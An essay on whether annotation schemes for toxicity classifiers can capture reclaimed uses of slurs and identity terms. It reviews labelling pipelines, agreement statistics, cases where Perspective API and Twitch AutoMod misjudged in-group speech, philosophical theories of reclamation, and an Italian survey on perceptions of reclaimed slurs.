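# Can annotation schemes capture reclaimed and community-relative meanings of identity terms?

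## Reclaimed words and how text is labelled for harm

A slur is a word that conventionally derogates people for belonging to a group. Many slurs have a neutral counterpart, such as "lesbian" or "gay", that refers to the same group without the insult. Reclamation is the use of a slur without derogation, usually by members of the group it targets, to express pride, solidarity or closeness. Reclaimed slurs are difficult for harm classifiers, the programs that online platforms and AI companies use to score text for toxicity, hate and the like. Developers train these programs on examples that people have labelled, and a post with a reclaimed slur shares its most conspicuous word with a post that abuses someone. An annotation scheme determines how posts are labelled. It includes the questions annotators answer, the categories and definitions, the context annotators see, the choice of annotators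 and the rule that combines their answers. If the scheme does not distinguish reclaimed uses from abusive ones, a classifier trained on its labels is unlikely to do so.

A slur's in-group is the people it targets and its out-group is everyone else, so a white gay man is in-group for the f-word and out-group for the n-word. In *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias*, Dorn, Morstatter and colleagues (2024) identify the in-group by replacing the slur with its neutral counterpart and asking whom that word refers to. Members of the in-group need not like the slur. Four of the study's six transgender and non-binary annotators said which slurs they identified with. All four chose "queer", two chose the f-word and one chose the t-word.

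### "Queer", the b-word and the n-word

"Queer" was once a stigmatising name for people who fell outside social norms of gender and sexuality. Some scholars now argue that its reclamation has succeeded, and Dorn and colleagues cite a ranking that puts it among the LGBTQ+ slurs least likely to offend. Some writers now use it as a neutral term. Sulmicelli (2023), in *Algorithmic content moderation and the LGBTQ+ community's freedom of expression*, uses it interchangeably with "LGBTQ+", though he cites in a footnote an author who rejects that kind of substitution.

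The b-word is now in general use. Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, note that restaurants and a lip balm have it in their names, and that people of every gender use it, some in camaraderie and some in hate. The n-word, by contrast, remains taboo in professional and social life, even though Black speakers have reclaimed it. People lose jobs over it, and white supremacists still use it to attack people.

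A word's acceptability can fall as well as rise, so these words don't fit neatly as late, middle and early stages of one process. In the early 2000s, casual homophobia made the f-word seem acceptable in American entertainment. Then in the mid-2010s, according to Chance and colleagues, advocacy and the growing visibility of queer people made the public reconsider. A set of labels therefore reflects how acceptable a word was when the labels were made.

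### One post on its way to a classifier

Dorn and colleagues quote a post by someone who listed non-binary pronouns in their Twitter profile: "Dear GOD I wish I had another queer coworker". Detoxify, an open-source toxicity classifier, rated the post highly toxic. To see how a classifier comes to give such a rating, suppose a developer collects this post as training data for a new one.

Labelling starts with collecting text, and some developers take whatever a platform holds. Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, based one public competition on about 2 million comments from the platform Civil Comments. Others search for particular words, as Chance and colleagues did when they gathered some 12,000 posts containing the f-word, the n-word or the b-word. A keyword search finds uses that a random sample would mostly miss, but it also changes how common those uses appear. Either way, developers usually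 collect the text without the pronouns in the writer's profile, the earlier messages or the friends who replied, and annotators cannot recover that context later.

Next the developer writes a guideline, whose exact wording can change how a comment is labelled. Jigsaw's public definition of toxicity describes a comment that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable *and* likely to make people leave a discussion. Its instructions to annotators joined the two conditions with "or", as *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) points out. The wish for a queer coworker is hard to call toxic under "and", since it would drive few people away, but under "or" an annotator can label it toxic just because they think "queer" is a rude word.

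Suppose three annotators read the post. One uses the word for herself and marks the post harmless. The other two remember it as a playground insult and mark the post toxic. Aggregation then combines their answers into one label or score. Under majority vote, the label is "toxic", and the finished dataset does not record the dissenting answer, even though the annotator who gave it may have been the only one who understood the post. Averaging would have given 0.67, which at least shows that someone disagreed, though not who or why.

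Training then adjusts the classifier's internal numbers until its scores on the labelled posts are close to their labels. If most training posts containing "queer" are labelled "toxic", the word is an easy way to predict the label, so the score for the word goes up. Finally, somebody picks a threshold, and any post that scores above it counts as toxic. Hartmann and colleagues mention that researchers have often used a threshold of 0.7 without much justification.

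Better labels alone can't fix all of this, because a classifier can only use what it receives as input. Suppose people post the same sentence a hundred times, eighty times as banter within the group and twenty times as abuse from outside, and every label is correct. A classifier that receives only the words has to give all hundred posts the same score for abuse, and the best-fitting score is about 0.2. If the platform removes only posts that score above 0.7, all the abuse stays up. If the proportions were reversed, the score would be about 0.8 and all the banter would come down too.

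Chatbot developers use another kind of label, preference data, which shows which of two model responses an annotator preferred. They train a reward model on this data to score responses, then use its scores to train a language model.

### Krippendorff's alpha

Before training, developers usually check whether their annotators agree. The crude measure is raw agreement, the share of posts on which two annotators gave the same answer. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for chance:

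alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ expected disagreement)

For a yes-or-no label, observed disagreement is the share of paired answers that differ. Expected disagreement is the share that would differ if someone reassigned all the answers at random. Alpha is 1 when annotators always agree, 0 when they agree about as often as the reassigned answers would, and negative when they agree less often.

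Suppose two annotators label 20 posts as "reclaimed" or "not reclaimed". Each marks one post as reclaimed, but they pick different posts. They disagree on those two and agree on the other 18, so raw agreement is 90% and observed disagreement is 0.10. Of the 40 labels, two are "reclaimed" and 38 are "not reclaimed", so the chance that two labels drawn at random without replacement differ is 2 × (2/40) × (38/39), or about 0.0974. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.10/0.0974, or about −0.03.

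The 90% agreement came entirely from posts that neither annotator marked as reclaimed, so the two annotators never agreed on a case the label is meant to find. If each had instead marked ten posts as reclaimed, nine of them the same, raw agreement would still be 90%, but alpha would be about 0.80, which Chance and colleagues treat as high.

So raw agreement is almost uninformative for a rare label. Alpha is better, but it is unstable with so few positive cases. If the second annotator had picked the same post as the first, alpha would have been 1 instead of −0.03. A study of whether annotators can recognise reclaimed uses needs a sample with a decent number of them, and should report that number next to alpha.

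A low alpha also does not show what caused it. Chance and colleagues had six Black annotators judge whether the n-word was reclaimed in 100 posts, and alpha was −0.025, nearly the same as in the toy example. But here the low alpha can't be explained by one label being rare. If only one answer in twenty had been "reclaimed", six annotators would have been unanimous on roughly three-quarters of the posts by luck alone. For the three slurs in the study, annotators were unanimous on this question for only 11% to 13% of posts, so they disagreed about a great many.

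### Who speaks and who judges

Divided how, though? Two different dependences can lie behind a split verdict. Speaker-relative meaning is what an utterance conveys or does, so far as that depends on who says it to whom. Annotator-relative judgment is a verdict on an utterance that varies with the person who gives it. Imagine a post that greets a friend with a slur for lesbians, and two lesbian annotators who judge it twice, once for each kind of author:

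| | Author is in-group | Author is out-group |
|---|---|---|
| First annotator | not harmful | harmful |
| Second annotator | harmful | harmful |

The verdict changes along the top row because the speaker changes. It also changes down the left-hand column, because the second annotator thinks that nobody should use the word.

An annotation scheme can record how judgments of harm change with the author's group but miss how they differ between annotators. Dorn and colleagues asked annotators to judge every post twice, once supposing an in-group author and once supposing an out-group author. Two people judged each post. If one is confident that a post is harmful coming from an in-group author and the other is confident that it isn't, averaging their answers gives an in-group score of 0.5. Annotators could also enter 0.5 when they were unsure whether a post was harmful, so the average doesn't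 distinguish confident disagreement from shared uncertainty.

The opposite scheme shows annotators the bare post, asks one question and stores each annotator's answer under a separate identifier. It preserves the differences between annotators but has no column for the speaker. It may also misrepresent those differences, because annotators who lack context supply their own. Chance and colleagues report a post about women (it uses the b-word) wanting "a lemonade moment". One annotator took it as a reference to Beyoncé, another found it nonsensical, and they gave opposite labels for its context. In the data this looks like a disagreement about one utterance, but the two annotators had pictured different utterances.

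In the same study, annotators still disagreed when the question specified whether the author was in-group. The researchers asked each annotator whether a moderation model should report the post as hate speech, first if the author were in-group and then if the author were out-group. Alpha was between 0.17 and 0.20 for the in-group version, depending on the slur, and between −0.06 and 0.25 for the out-group version. The researchers recruited small groups of annotators through organisations such as Queer in AI and Black in AI, and the annotators still had to imagine the rest of the situation. Even so, the result is decent evidence that labels depend separately on the speaker and on the annotator, so a scheme that specifies the speaker still has to account for differences between annotators.

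### Drag performers and Perspective API

The best-known case of a classifier misjudging in-group speech involves Perspective API, a free service that scores the toxicity of short texts from 0 to 1. Jigsaw launched it in 2017, and at its peak it handled 500 million requests a day. Problems with identity terms appeared immediately. In August 2017 "I am a woman" scored twice as high as "I am a man", according to *Not Judging a User by Their Cover* (2020). AlgorithmWatch's *Automated moderation tool from Google* reports that a sentence in which "a Black woman" agrees with the previous comment scored 32%, against 3% for "a French man".

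Dias Oliva, Antonialli and Gomes (2021), in *Fighting Hate Speech, Silencing Drag Queens*, studied the problem in real accounts rather than test sentences. They started from research on mock impoliteness, the friendly insults some LGBTQ people use to toughen each other against hostility. Among drag queens, for example, the b-word can be a term of endearment, as a researcher explains in Leiden University's *Why a drag queen is given less exposure than a white supremacist* (2020). The study used Perspective to score about 114,000 tweets by former contestants of the television show *RuPaul's Drag Race* and by white nationalists from a list in HuffPost. By Sulmicelli's account, toxicity levels ranged from about 17% to 38% for the drag queens' accounts and from 21% to 29% for the white nationalists'. Perspective rated a significant number of drag queens as more toxic than people who openly campaign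 for white supremacy.

The comparison is striking, but the gap has two causes. Toxicity in Jigsaw's sense is close to rudeness, so a white nationalist who writes politely can get a low score even when the tool works as intended. Part of the gap therefore comes from using a measure of rudeness to look for hate. The other part comes from misreading friendly rudeness, for which the account-level figures are only indirect evidence because they don't show which tweets raised the scores.

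The researchers also used Perspective to score words on their own. The b-word got 98% and the f-word 91%, as one might expect from a program with no context. But "gay" got 76%, "lesbian" 61% and "queer" 51%, and the first two are neutral terms with no insult to reclaim. Perspective tended to give short inputs high scores regardless of content, so the exact figures deserve some caution. They still fit the mechanism described above, in which a word takes on the label of the texts it often appears in.

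Perspective changed after this early criticism, and *Not Judging a User by Their Cover* found it much improved by 2020. But when Chance and colleagues compared its identity-attack scores with their annotators' verdicts, no post containing the n-word scored below 0.40. Perspective in effect scored the word as if the author were not Black. The average gap between score and verdict for that word was 0.14 when annotators assumed an out-group author and 0.42 when they assumed an in-group one.

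As of early December 2026 the service is still running, but Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as its last day, and the company stopped taking requests for access in February. Its errors will persist after it closes. Hartmann and colleagues found 29 papers in which researchers had used Perspective to filter language models' training text, a step that disproportionately removes reclaimed slurs and other LGBTQ+ content. Detoxify, which rated the wish for a queer coworker so harshly, was trained on the datasets of Jigsaw's public competitions.

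Perspective was not unusual. For *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry* (2025), Shukla, Chong and colleagues sent more than 107,000 comments through AutoMod, the chat filter of the streaming site Twitch. It blocked up to 89.5% of harmless messages that used sensitive words to teach or encourage, which Twitch's rules allow. On some datasets it let through as much as 94% of the hateful messages, but it caught all of them once the researchers added slurs. In *Queering the Audits* (2026), participants say that drag performers still lose content disproportionately and that queer creators have learned to censor themselves in advance.

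## What a reclaimed word means and what a label must record

Someone might post the message "Half the f-words in town came to Sam's party." Sam's boyfriend might write it the next morning, delighted with the turnout. A straight neighbour might write it to complain about the noise. Sam's oldest friend, a straight woman who has gone to gay bars with him for twenty years, might write it too. Most people would judge the boyfriend and the neighbour differently, and many would hesitate over the friend, although the words are the same.

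Philosophers of language disagree about what distinguishes a reclaimed use of a word from a derogatory one, and each theory implies that an annotator needs different facts. Together, the theories involve six kinds of fact, each of which could be a field in an annotation scheme: the sense of the word, the speaker's group, the audience, the speaker's attitude, the relationship between the people involved, and the norms of their community.

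### Two meanings and the reclamation worry

Most theories of slurs hold that the insult is part of the word's conventional meaning. *Social Identity, Indexicality, and the Appropriation of Slurs* (Ritchie 2017) calls these theories "content-based". On one version, someone who calls Sam an f-word claims that he is gay and contemptible for it. On another, the word refers to gay men just as its neutral counterpart does, but also presupposes the contempt, in the way that "Andy quit smoking" presupposes that Andy smoked. The presupposition survives negation, since "Andy did not quit smoking" also presupposes that he smoked. That would explain why "Sam isn't an f-word" still insults gay men, and why an annotator can't clear a post just because it contains "not".

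If the insult is part of the meaning, reclaimed uses need an explanation, and the popular one is that the word has gained a second meaning. Robin Jeshion defended a version of this in 2020. According to Cepollaro and Zeman's *Editors' Introduction* (2020), she distinguishes pride reclamation from insular reclamation. Her example of pride reclamation is "queer", which group members use to express pride in belonging to the group, and which they expect and encourage outsiders to use too. Her example of insular reclamation is the n-word, which group members use among themselves to express camaraderie, and which outsiders may not use.

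The histories of the two words fit this distinction fairly well. In *Reclamation*, Popa-Wyatt describes a flyer that activists handed out at New York's 1990 Pride. It argued for "queer" as a name and marked the founding of the group Queer Nation. After the civil rights reforms of 1964, the Black comedians Dick Gregory and Richard Pryor also made political points by using the n-word in public, but the word never became a workable name for an activist group.

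On the two-meanings view, labelling a reclaimed slur is like labelling "bank" as a river bank or a financial one. The annotator records whether the f-word is used in its harmless sense, as the boyfriend uses it, or in its insulting sense, as the neighbour does. The annotator also has to know whether the community welcomes outsiders' use of the harmless sense, because this is where pride and insular reclamation differ.

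But any speaker can use either meaning of "bank". Ritchie credits the objection that follows to Anderson and Lepore's *Slurring Words* (2011). If a slur simply has two meanings, any speaker should be able to choose the harmless one, yet the neighbour can't excuse himself by saying that he meant it that way. This is the reclamation worry, which Ritchie calls the appropriation worry. It applies only to words that have both meanings at once and whose harmless meaning is available only to insiders. Ritchie therefore doesn't discuss "queer", since she holds that anyone can now use its newer meaning.

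### Who gets to use the harmless meaning?

Ritchie answers that the reclaimed meaning contains a "we". When a woman says, "We are less likely to contract the disease than men are," she makes a claim about women. A man can't make that claim with the same sentence because his "we" has to include him. Ritchie thinks reclaimed slurs work the same way. The reclaimed b-word means roughly "we women are laudable for being women", as Cepollaro (2017) puts it in *Let's Not Worry about the Reclamation Worry*. The boyfriend's message then means something like "Half of us gay men in town, and good for us, came to Sam's party." The neighbour can't say that because the "us" doesn't include him.

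An annotator who accepts this account needs to know the speaker's group, but that isn't enough. Ritchie holds that members of the group can still use the word in its old sense, as when one woman insults another with the b-word, so a guideline that cleared every in-group author would get some cases wrong. She also allows that a few outsiders gain "insider" status, citing Randall Kennedy, who thinks a white person may properly use the n-word in some friendships. Sam's oldest friend might have that status, so the annotator would need to know about the relationship as well.

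Cepollaro thinks the "we" is unnecessary. She draws a comparison with the Italian question "Lei gradisce del tè?", which can mean "Would you like some tea?" in formal speech or "Would she like some tea?" Only someone on formal terms with the listener can successfully use it to mean "you", and the listener has to see the relationship the same way. So ordinary words also have meanings that depend on the speaker's social position. She adds that the "we" doesn't fit some uses, since a scholar who talks about "Queer Studies" need not count herself among the people the word describes.

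Ritchie can answer that she had already excluded "queer", and that a "we" explains why reclaimed slurs build solidarity, which the Italian pronoun doesn't. Her exceptions are a bigger problem. If the friend can use the word because other people accept her as an insider, then perhaps the boyfriend can use it for the same reason, and the "we" is unnecessary. Cepollaro makes this argument, and it seems a good one.

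Cepollaro replaces group membership with "authoritativeness", which is how readily hearers believe that the speaker rejects the bigotry and thinks well of the group. Belonging to the group is one of the safest ways to be believed, but other things count too. She imagines two gay men, John and Peter, who each use the f-word about a mutual friend. John has spent his life fighting homophobia, while Peter has told very few people that he is gay and avoids the subject. Cepollaro expects their friend Bob, who knows all this, to accept John's use without hesitation and to feel uneasy about Peter's. She adds that the more people reclaim a word, the less authoritativeness anyone needs to use it.

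This intuition is about a single imagined case, and a reader might reasonably not share it. If Cepollaro is right, however, annotators need to know the speaker's attitude and whether the audience would believe the speaker holds it, which is hard to judge from a stranger's post. A scheme that treated visible activism as evidence of a reclaimed use would also disadvantage people who aren't out.

Lo Guercio and Carranza (2025), in *A metapragmatic stereotype‐based account of reclamation*, also defend content-based theories against the worry. They give a sociolinguistic explanation of the restriction, based on metapragmatic stereotypes, which are roughly shared beliefs about what kind of person uses an expression and in what kind of situation. If everyone associates the friendly f-word with gay men talking to each other, the neighbour's use won't come across as friendly, even if the friendly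 meaning is in the dictionary. An annotator would have to know what the relevant community associates with the word and whether the speaker fits that association.

### Irony and defiance

On Claudia Bianchi's echoic view, from 2014, a reclaimed slur keeps its insulting meaning and gains no second one. The speaker echoes the way bigots talk while rejecting it, much as someone caught in a downpour says "lovely weather" to mock the forecast. The boyfriend's message is then a joke at the neighbour's expense, meaning that the people the neighbour would call f-words had a wonderful time. Cepollaro and Zeman point out that on this view someone could reclaim a slur on a single occasion, without a community's backing, although enough repetition might turn the ironic use into a second meaning.

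The annotator needs to know the speaker's attitude, and the label "ironic" doesn't capture it. Suppose somebody smirks and calls a notorious womaniser the f-slur. The remark is ironic, but the irony is only about whether he is gay, and the contempt for gay men remains. The guideline would need a question about what the irony is aimed at.

Jeshion objects that the echoic view doesn't cover pride reclamation, because people who chant "We're here, we're queer" aren't being ironic. A defender of the view could reply that the irony came first and the sincerity followed once the new use had caught on. The 1990 flyer gives this some support, since it describes "queer" as "a sly and ironic weapon". But the same flyer announces quite seriously that its writers have chosen the word as their name, so irony probably explains only part of the reclamation.

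A more recent view treats slurs as warnings, each made up of a statement and a command. On this view, the message about the party means "Half the gay men in town came to Sam's party. Despise gay men!" In banter the speaker gives the command ironically and so conveys its opposite. In pride reclamation the speaker gives it literally, to show that the contempt no longer hurts, like a boxer who invites an opponent to hit him. The words mean the same thing in the neighbour's complaint, the boyfriend's joke and a marcher's chant, so the annotator again needs the speaker's attitude to tell them apart. For pride reclamation, the annotator also needs to know the speaker's group, because only a target of the contempt can show resilience to it.

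The boxer comparison fits a protest chant better than a university catalogue that lists "Queer Studies". Supporters of the view say that outsiders repeat the word in solidarity, but a registrar can list the subject without feeling solidarity.

### Prohibitions and communities of practice

Anderson and Lepore think that a slur offends because it is taboo, not because of its meaning, and that anyone who utters it breaks the prohibition. This explains why people can take offence even when a speaker only quotes the word. It also makes the neighbour's message easy to label. To label the boyfriend's, the annotator has to know whether the prohibition has an exemption and whom it covers. The prohibition alone doesn't explain why there should be an exemption, and Cepollaro notes that theories which don't give slurs an insulting meaning still have to explain why the offence disappears in reclaimed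 uses.

In 2018, Luvell Anderson offered an explanation that, in Popa-Wyatt's summary, ties insiders' and outsiders' uses of a slur to different communities of practice, groups of people who do things together and develop shared ways of talking. Among insiders, the n-word can express camaraderie or mild derogation, or simply describe someone. Anderson distinguishes "addressing", which presents a person as worthy of praise or recognition, from "calling", which presents them as contemptible.

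A community of practice differs from a demographic group. A gay man who has just moved to town, and whose old friends never used the f-word, belongs to the group the word targets but is new to the way Sam's friends talk. A scheme that records an author as "gay" or "Black" therefore records only a proxy for membership in a community of practice, which is what matters on Anderson's account.

Appealing to community norms also raises the question of which community's norms apply. In *Contested Slurs*, Bolinger imagines an elderly neighbour who recommends hiring Asian workers, uses derogatory old terms for them, and insists that she means nothing rude. Her sincerity would not settle whether the terms derogate. Bolinger considers it close to a platitude that this is largely independent of the speaker's intentions and of whether listeners take offence. It depends on a community's practices at a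 given time. "Gypsy", for example, is a slur for the Roma in European varieties of English, but its status in American English is less clear.

Bolinger sets aside in-group uses, but the neighbour in her example still shows why recording a speaker's attitude is not enough, because a label that recorded only the neighbour's goodwill would miss the problem with her words. Annotators in Ohio and Manchester could also answer "Is this word a slur?" differently and both be right about their own communities, so the question has to name the community.

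### Assigning roles

Popa-Wyatt focuses on what a speaker does with a slur. In work with Jeremy Wyatt, she argued that a slurring utterance assigns roles in a conversation, with the speaker taking a dominant role and giving the target a subordinate one. This works only if, among other conditions, a power imbalance between them is plausible. When a gay man uses the f-word of himself and his friends, he doesn't fit the dominant role, so the act misfires, as a wedding does when the officiant has no authority to marry anyone. If the group keeps producing such misfires, proudly and together, a rival act can develop that gives its members a powerful role instead.

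Psychological experiments give this some support. Adam Galinsky and colleagues reported in 2013 that people felt more powerful after labelling themselves with a slur, and that observers saw both them and their group as more powerful. The effects did not appear with the descriptive word "woman" or the majority label "straight".

Popa-Wyatt also models the contest over a word as a game. The payoffs are changes in power, with the bigot's first:

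| | Target proudly self-labels | Target does not |
|---|---|---|
| Bigot uses the slur | (−1, +1) or (0, 0) | (+1, −1) |
| Bigot does not | (−1, +1) | (0, 0) |

The target does better by self-labelling whatever the bigot does. The bigot's best choice depends on the top-left cell, where both use the word. If the two acts cancel out at (0, 0), the bigot always does better by using the slur, scoring 0 instead of −1 when the target self-labels and +1 instead of 0 when the target stays silent. If the self-label wins at (−1, +1), the slur gains the bigot nothing against a target who self-labels but still benefits the bigot against one who stays silent.

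Popa-Wyatt chose these payoffs for illustration and did not measure them, but the game shows how a group can have a strong incentive to reclaim a word while bigots have a strong incentive to keep using it. Both can happen within seconds of each other, as in one of her examples, where marchers at a Pride parade chant "queer" and a homophobic onlooker shouts it back at them.

An annotator labelling the party message would need to know who holds what power over whom, because the neighbour's version puts gay men beneath him and the boyfriend's can't. Popa-Wyatt thinks friendly uses by outsiders often backfire because an outsider so easily evokes the oppressor, but that very close friends are sometimes allowed to use the word once its reclaimed use is well established. Sam's oldest friend may be safe using it in a private chat but much less so in front of strangers.

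Insiders can also use slurs to put each other down, which is a difficulty for Popa-Wyatt's account. She herself reports that less conspicuous gay men used slurs for flamboyant ones, and that some of those uses may have been derogatory. She could reply that one gay man can have more standing than another, so the speaker may still fit the dominant role. That seems plausible, but it means that knowing both men are gay isn't enough to determine the label.

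### Sound, spelling and history

Una Stojnić and Ernie Lepore's book *Inflammatory Language* is the subject of a symposium in the Croatian Journal of Philosophy (2025, published March 2026). *The Evolving Understanding of Slurs* (Stojnić and Lepore, 2025) summarises the book's argument. Stojnić and Lepore think a slur offends because of the negative associations of particular sounds and spellings, which they call articulations, and not because of its meaning or the word itself.

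Part of their case is that a slur can still offend when the speaker denies any insulting content. They give an example with a fictional slur from *Harry Potter*. "Hermione is a mudblood, and I love mudbloods!" isn't contradictory, but it would still offend. They also cite words that merely resemble slurs. An instructor explained to a class that a common Mandarin filler word corresponds to "that", then pronounced it. Students took offence because it sounds like the n-word, although nobody had used or mentioned a slur.

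Spelling may matter for annotation. Black speakers' reclaimed uses of the n-word sometimes drop the final "r", and people argue over whether that version is less offensive or easier to reclaim. A developer who standardises spelling before annotation removes this difference. But spelling doesn't identify the speaker, and Stojnić and Lepore say both versions are plainly offensive when outsiders use them.

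Antony (2025) raises an objection to this in *A Defense of Lexical Accounts of Slurs*. An insider and an outsider can pronounce a reclaimed slur identically, yet only the outsider's use offends. Antony concludes that the difference must lie in what hearers know about the speaker. On her view, a slur offends because people recognise a word with a certain history, typically a name that others imposed on a group under oppression. Stojnić and Lepore do say that associations vary with hearers and circumstances, so they could hold that the same sound has different associations when it comes from Sam's boyfriend. But then the speaker's identity explains much of the difference, and an annotator needs to know it after all.

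Jeshion (2025), in *Slurs, Inflammatory Language, and the Specificity Problem*, replies that one mechanism doesn't have to explain everything. A slur's meaning can explain how speakers derogate people with it, while associations explain why hearers may be hurt by a word that only sounds similar. Davis and McCready (2020), in *The Instability of Slurs*, also separate the two effects. In their account, listeners are offended by what the slur invokes, while derogation comes from what listeners infer about the speaker's attitudes and intentions.

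That separation is useful whichever theory is right. Suppose the boyfriend's message upsets another gay man who grew up hearing the f-word from bullies. The boyfriend derogated nobody, and the other man's hurt is real. An annotator given a single question, such as "Is this offensive?", has to choose which of these facts to record, but could record both if given two questions.

### Can outsiders reclaim a slur?

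Cepollaro and López de Sa (2022), in *Who Reclaims Slurs?*, argue that outsiders sometimes succeed in reclaiming slurs, so the usual restriction to in-group members is only an approximation. One possible example comes from Cepollaro, who says that gay men can sometimes use the b-word in a reclaimed way although men in general can't. Another comes from Ritchie, who mentions supporters of the Brazilian football club Flamengo. Rival fans insulted them with a slur for people who live in slums, and they adopted it as a term of solidarity. Ritchie regards the supporters as close to an in-group because the rivals had applied the word to them.

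Sincerity and quotation do not always give an outsider permission to use a reclaimed word. Cepollaro describes a scene from the television series *Treme* in which a white man who identifies with Black New Orleans repeats a remark containing the n-word in a bar with Black customers. He is explicitly quoting a Black musician, and somebody punches him anyway.

Popa-Wyatt holds that outsiders lack the standing to start reclaiming a word on a group's behalf, and none of these examples clearly refutes her, except possibly Flamengo. The examples do show that outsiders can sometimes join a reclamation, either because the word is now open to everyone, as "queer" is in "Queer Studies", or because particular people have accepted them. Finding out how often communities give such permission would require surveys rather than invented cases.

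Members of the in-group also disagree with each other about reclaimed uses. Some Black writers, such as Jabari Asim, think that in-group uses of the n-word prolong the racism behind it, while Kennedy sees many of them as defiance. A speaker's group is good evidence about how to read a slur, but an annotator who treats it as a rule will misjudge outsiders whose friends in the group accept their use of the word, and insiders who use it with hostility. The annotator will also overlook insiders who object to anyone using it.

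### "Autistic"

The same variation can affect words that aren't slurs. "Autistic" began as a medical term, and many of its ordinary uses simply describe people. Cepollaro, Jorba and Petrolini (2026), in *The Case of 'Autistic'*, conclude that it isn't a standard slur, partly because of these descriptive uses and partly because it is itself the neutral term and so has no neutral counterpart. Yet people also use it as an insult, either against autistic people because they are autistic or against people they assume are not autistic, to mock them for some stereotyped trait.

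An identity term can be insulting even in a kind message. Cepollaro and colleagues describe a man who wrote on a gaming forum, just after his mother's death, that his confused feelings made him wonder if he was "autistic or something". Another user comforted him by saying that he was behaving normally and wasn't "being autistic". Neither meant to insult anyone, but the reassurance implies that being autistic would be bad. Many annotators would probably see nothing wrong with the exchange, but an autistic annotator might.

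Autistic people who use the word with pride are partly answering such uses, but they are also objecting to "person with autism", a phrase that other people introduced out of respect. Cepollaro and colleagues draw on Jim Sinclair's argument that people separate a characteristic from the person only once they have decided it is negative. People don't call a parent a "person with offspring", for example. But readers disagree about which terms are respectful, and Cepollaro and colleagues also quote a parent who cringes when someone refers to their son as "the autistic".

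Strictly speaking, this isn't the reclamation of a slur, and Cepollaro and colleagues extend the idea to cover it. But it matters for annotation because a developer who collects posts with a list of slurs will miss it, and a field for word sense would help little. "She is autistic" can refer to the same condition in a diagnosis, a sneer and a declaration of pride, while the attitude behind the sentence and a community's view of the phrase differ. The paper mentions that many Deaf people similarly prefer "Deaf" with a capital letter, which is lost if a developer converts the text to lower case.

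### What the annotator would need

The table below shows the role each of the six fields plays in each account. "Yes" means the verdict on a use depends on the field, and "clue" means the field is only evidence for something else that matters. A dash means the field plays no direct role.

| Account | Word sense | Speaker's group | Audience | Attitude | Relationship | Community norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
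| Pride and insular meanings (Jeshion's 2020 view) | yes | for insular uses | – | clue | – | yes |
| Built-in "we" (Ritchie) | yes | yes | – | clue | for accepted outsiders | – |
| Authoritativeness (Cepollaro) | yes | clue | yes | yes | clue | yes |
| Metapragmatic stereotypes (Lo Guercio and Carranza) | yes | yes | – | – | – | yes |
| Ironic echo (Bianchi) | – | clue | clue | yes | clue | – |
| Slurs as warnings | – | for pride uses | – | yes | – | – |
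| Prohibition (Anderson and Lepore) | – | yes | – | – | – | yes |
| Communities of practice (Anderson) | – | clue | clue | yes | clue | yes |
| Assigned roles (Popa-Wyatt) | – | yes | yes | – | yes | yes |
| Articulations (Stojnić and Lepore) | – | – | yes | – | – | yes |
| History of the word (Antony) | – | yes | – | clue | – | yes |

Some of these entries are debatable, but the pattern doesn't depend on any one of them. Ten of the eleven accounts use the speaker's group in some way, and eight make the verdict depend on a community norm. Only four need a word sense. A developer can therefore design a scheme without first deciding which philosopher is right. A scheme that recorded the speaker's group, the speaker's attitude and the community's norm would cover most of what the accounts require, though it would miss the close friend whose permission to use the word depends on a relationship.

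The text of a post can't reliably supply any of the six fields. It gives the exact spelling only if nobody has cleaned it up. It often gives clues to attitude, and it reveals the speaker's group or audience if the author mentions them. If the party message continued "and I've never been prouder of us", most annotators would infer a gay author and a friendly attitude, although someone could write the same words in mockery. Annotators usually have to learn about relationships and community norms from other sources, such as earlier messages or people who know the community.

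Annotators routinely fill in the word sense field from the text alone for ordinary ambiguous words. If "bank" appears near "river", it hardly matters who wrote the sentence. "Half the f-words in town came to Sam's party" has no such neighbouring word, and on accounts that posit two senses, the sense depends largely on who is speaking. Annotators who see only the text have to guess who the speaker is and choose the sense that fits their guess.

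## Finding out how a community uses its words

A developer can spare annotators some of this guessing by asking the community first. In 2024 Marco Cuccarini and colleagues began with labelling instead. They searched a set of Italian tweets for 17 anti-LGBT+ slurs, found 1,742 tweets, and had three expert annotators decide whether each slur was derogatory or reclaimed. They also faced the question of who has the authority to say which words people can reclaim, and who may use them, and expertise didn't settle it. Marra, Ferrando and colleagues (2026) put that question to Italian speakers in *How is the reclamation of slurs perceived in Italian?*, a survey intended as groundwork for later annotation.

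### Focus groups, surveys, corpora and experiments

Marra and colleagues began with a focus group of four LGBT+ people, who discussed some of the tweets. A group this small can show which distinctions matter to its members, and so which questions to include in a questionnaire, but not how common an opinion is.

A survey can count opinions, but it relies on self-reports, and using a word is different from accepting it. In *Linguistic Reclamation in the LGBTQ+ Community*, Nakashima grades terms by the share of a sample who report using them. One phrase fell between 10% and 50%. Most participants who elaborated said that they never used it themselves but that other community members did, mostly without objection. If the survey had asked only about people's own use, the phrase would have looked less accepted than it was.

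A corpus, or collection of texts, shows what people write, including forms that nobody thought to ask about. In one of the Italian tweets, the writer describes herself using a slur for gay men with a feminine ending added. Eva Nossem argued in 2019 that this ending gives the word new subversive potential. Elena Pepponi disagrees. She thinks the feminine form can insult too, and that its adjectival uses are more likely to be reclaimed. More tweets would help to settle this, because the grammar is visible in the text. But tweets are a poor guide to norms. Another writer in the same set claims the right to use three slurs because nobody uses them as insults any more, but a different tweet in the set uses one of them as an insult.

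Experiments can show what a word causes, such as a change in a listener's mood, but researchers first have to know which words to test. In *The Use and Perception of Reclaimed Group Labels*, Klysing, Braun and colleagues ran a pilot study with 102 people to identify the English terms for lesbians and gay men before running an experiment with 276 people.

### The Italian survey

The questionnaire opened with ten sentences from the tweets, half of which the experts had labelled as reclaimed. Later questions covered whether respondents had heard reclaimed language in daily life, whether they had used it, and who could legitimately use it. Of the 279 respondents, 132 were LGBT+ and 136 were cisgender and heterosexual. The researchers put the other 11 in neither group because their answers about gender or orientation were missing or unclear.

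Among LGBT+ respondents, 78% said they had used reclaimed terms and 13.6% said they hadn't. Among cisgender and heterosexual respondents, about 32% said they had, 50% said they hadn't, and the remaining 18.4% weren't sure. A straight person who repeats a gay friend's joke, for example, may not know whether that counts as using a reclaimed term.

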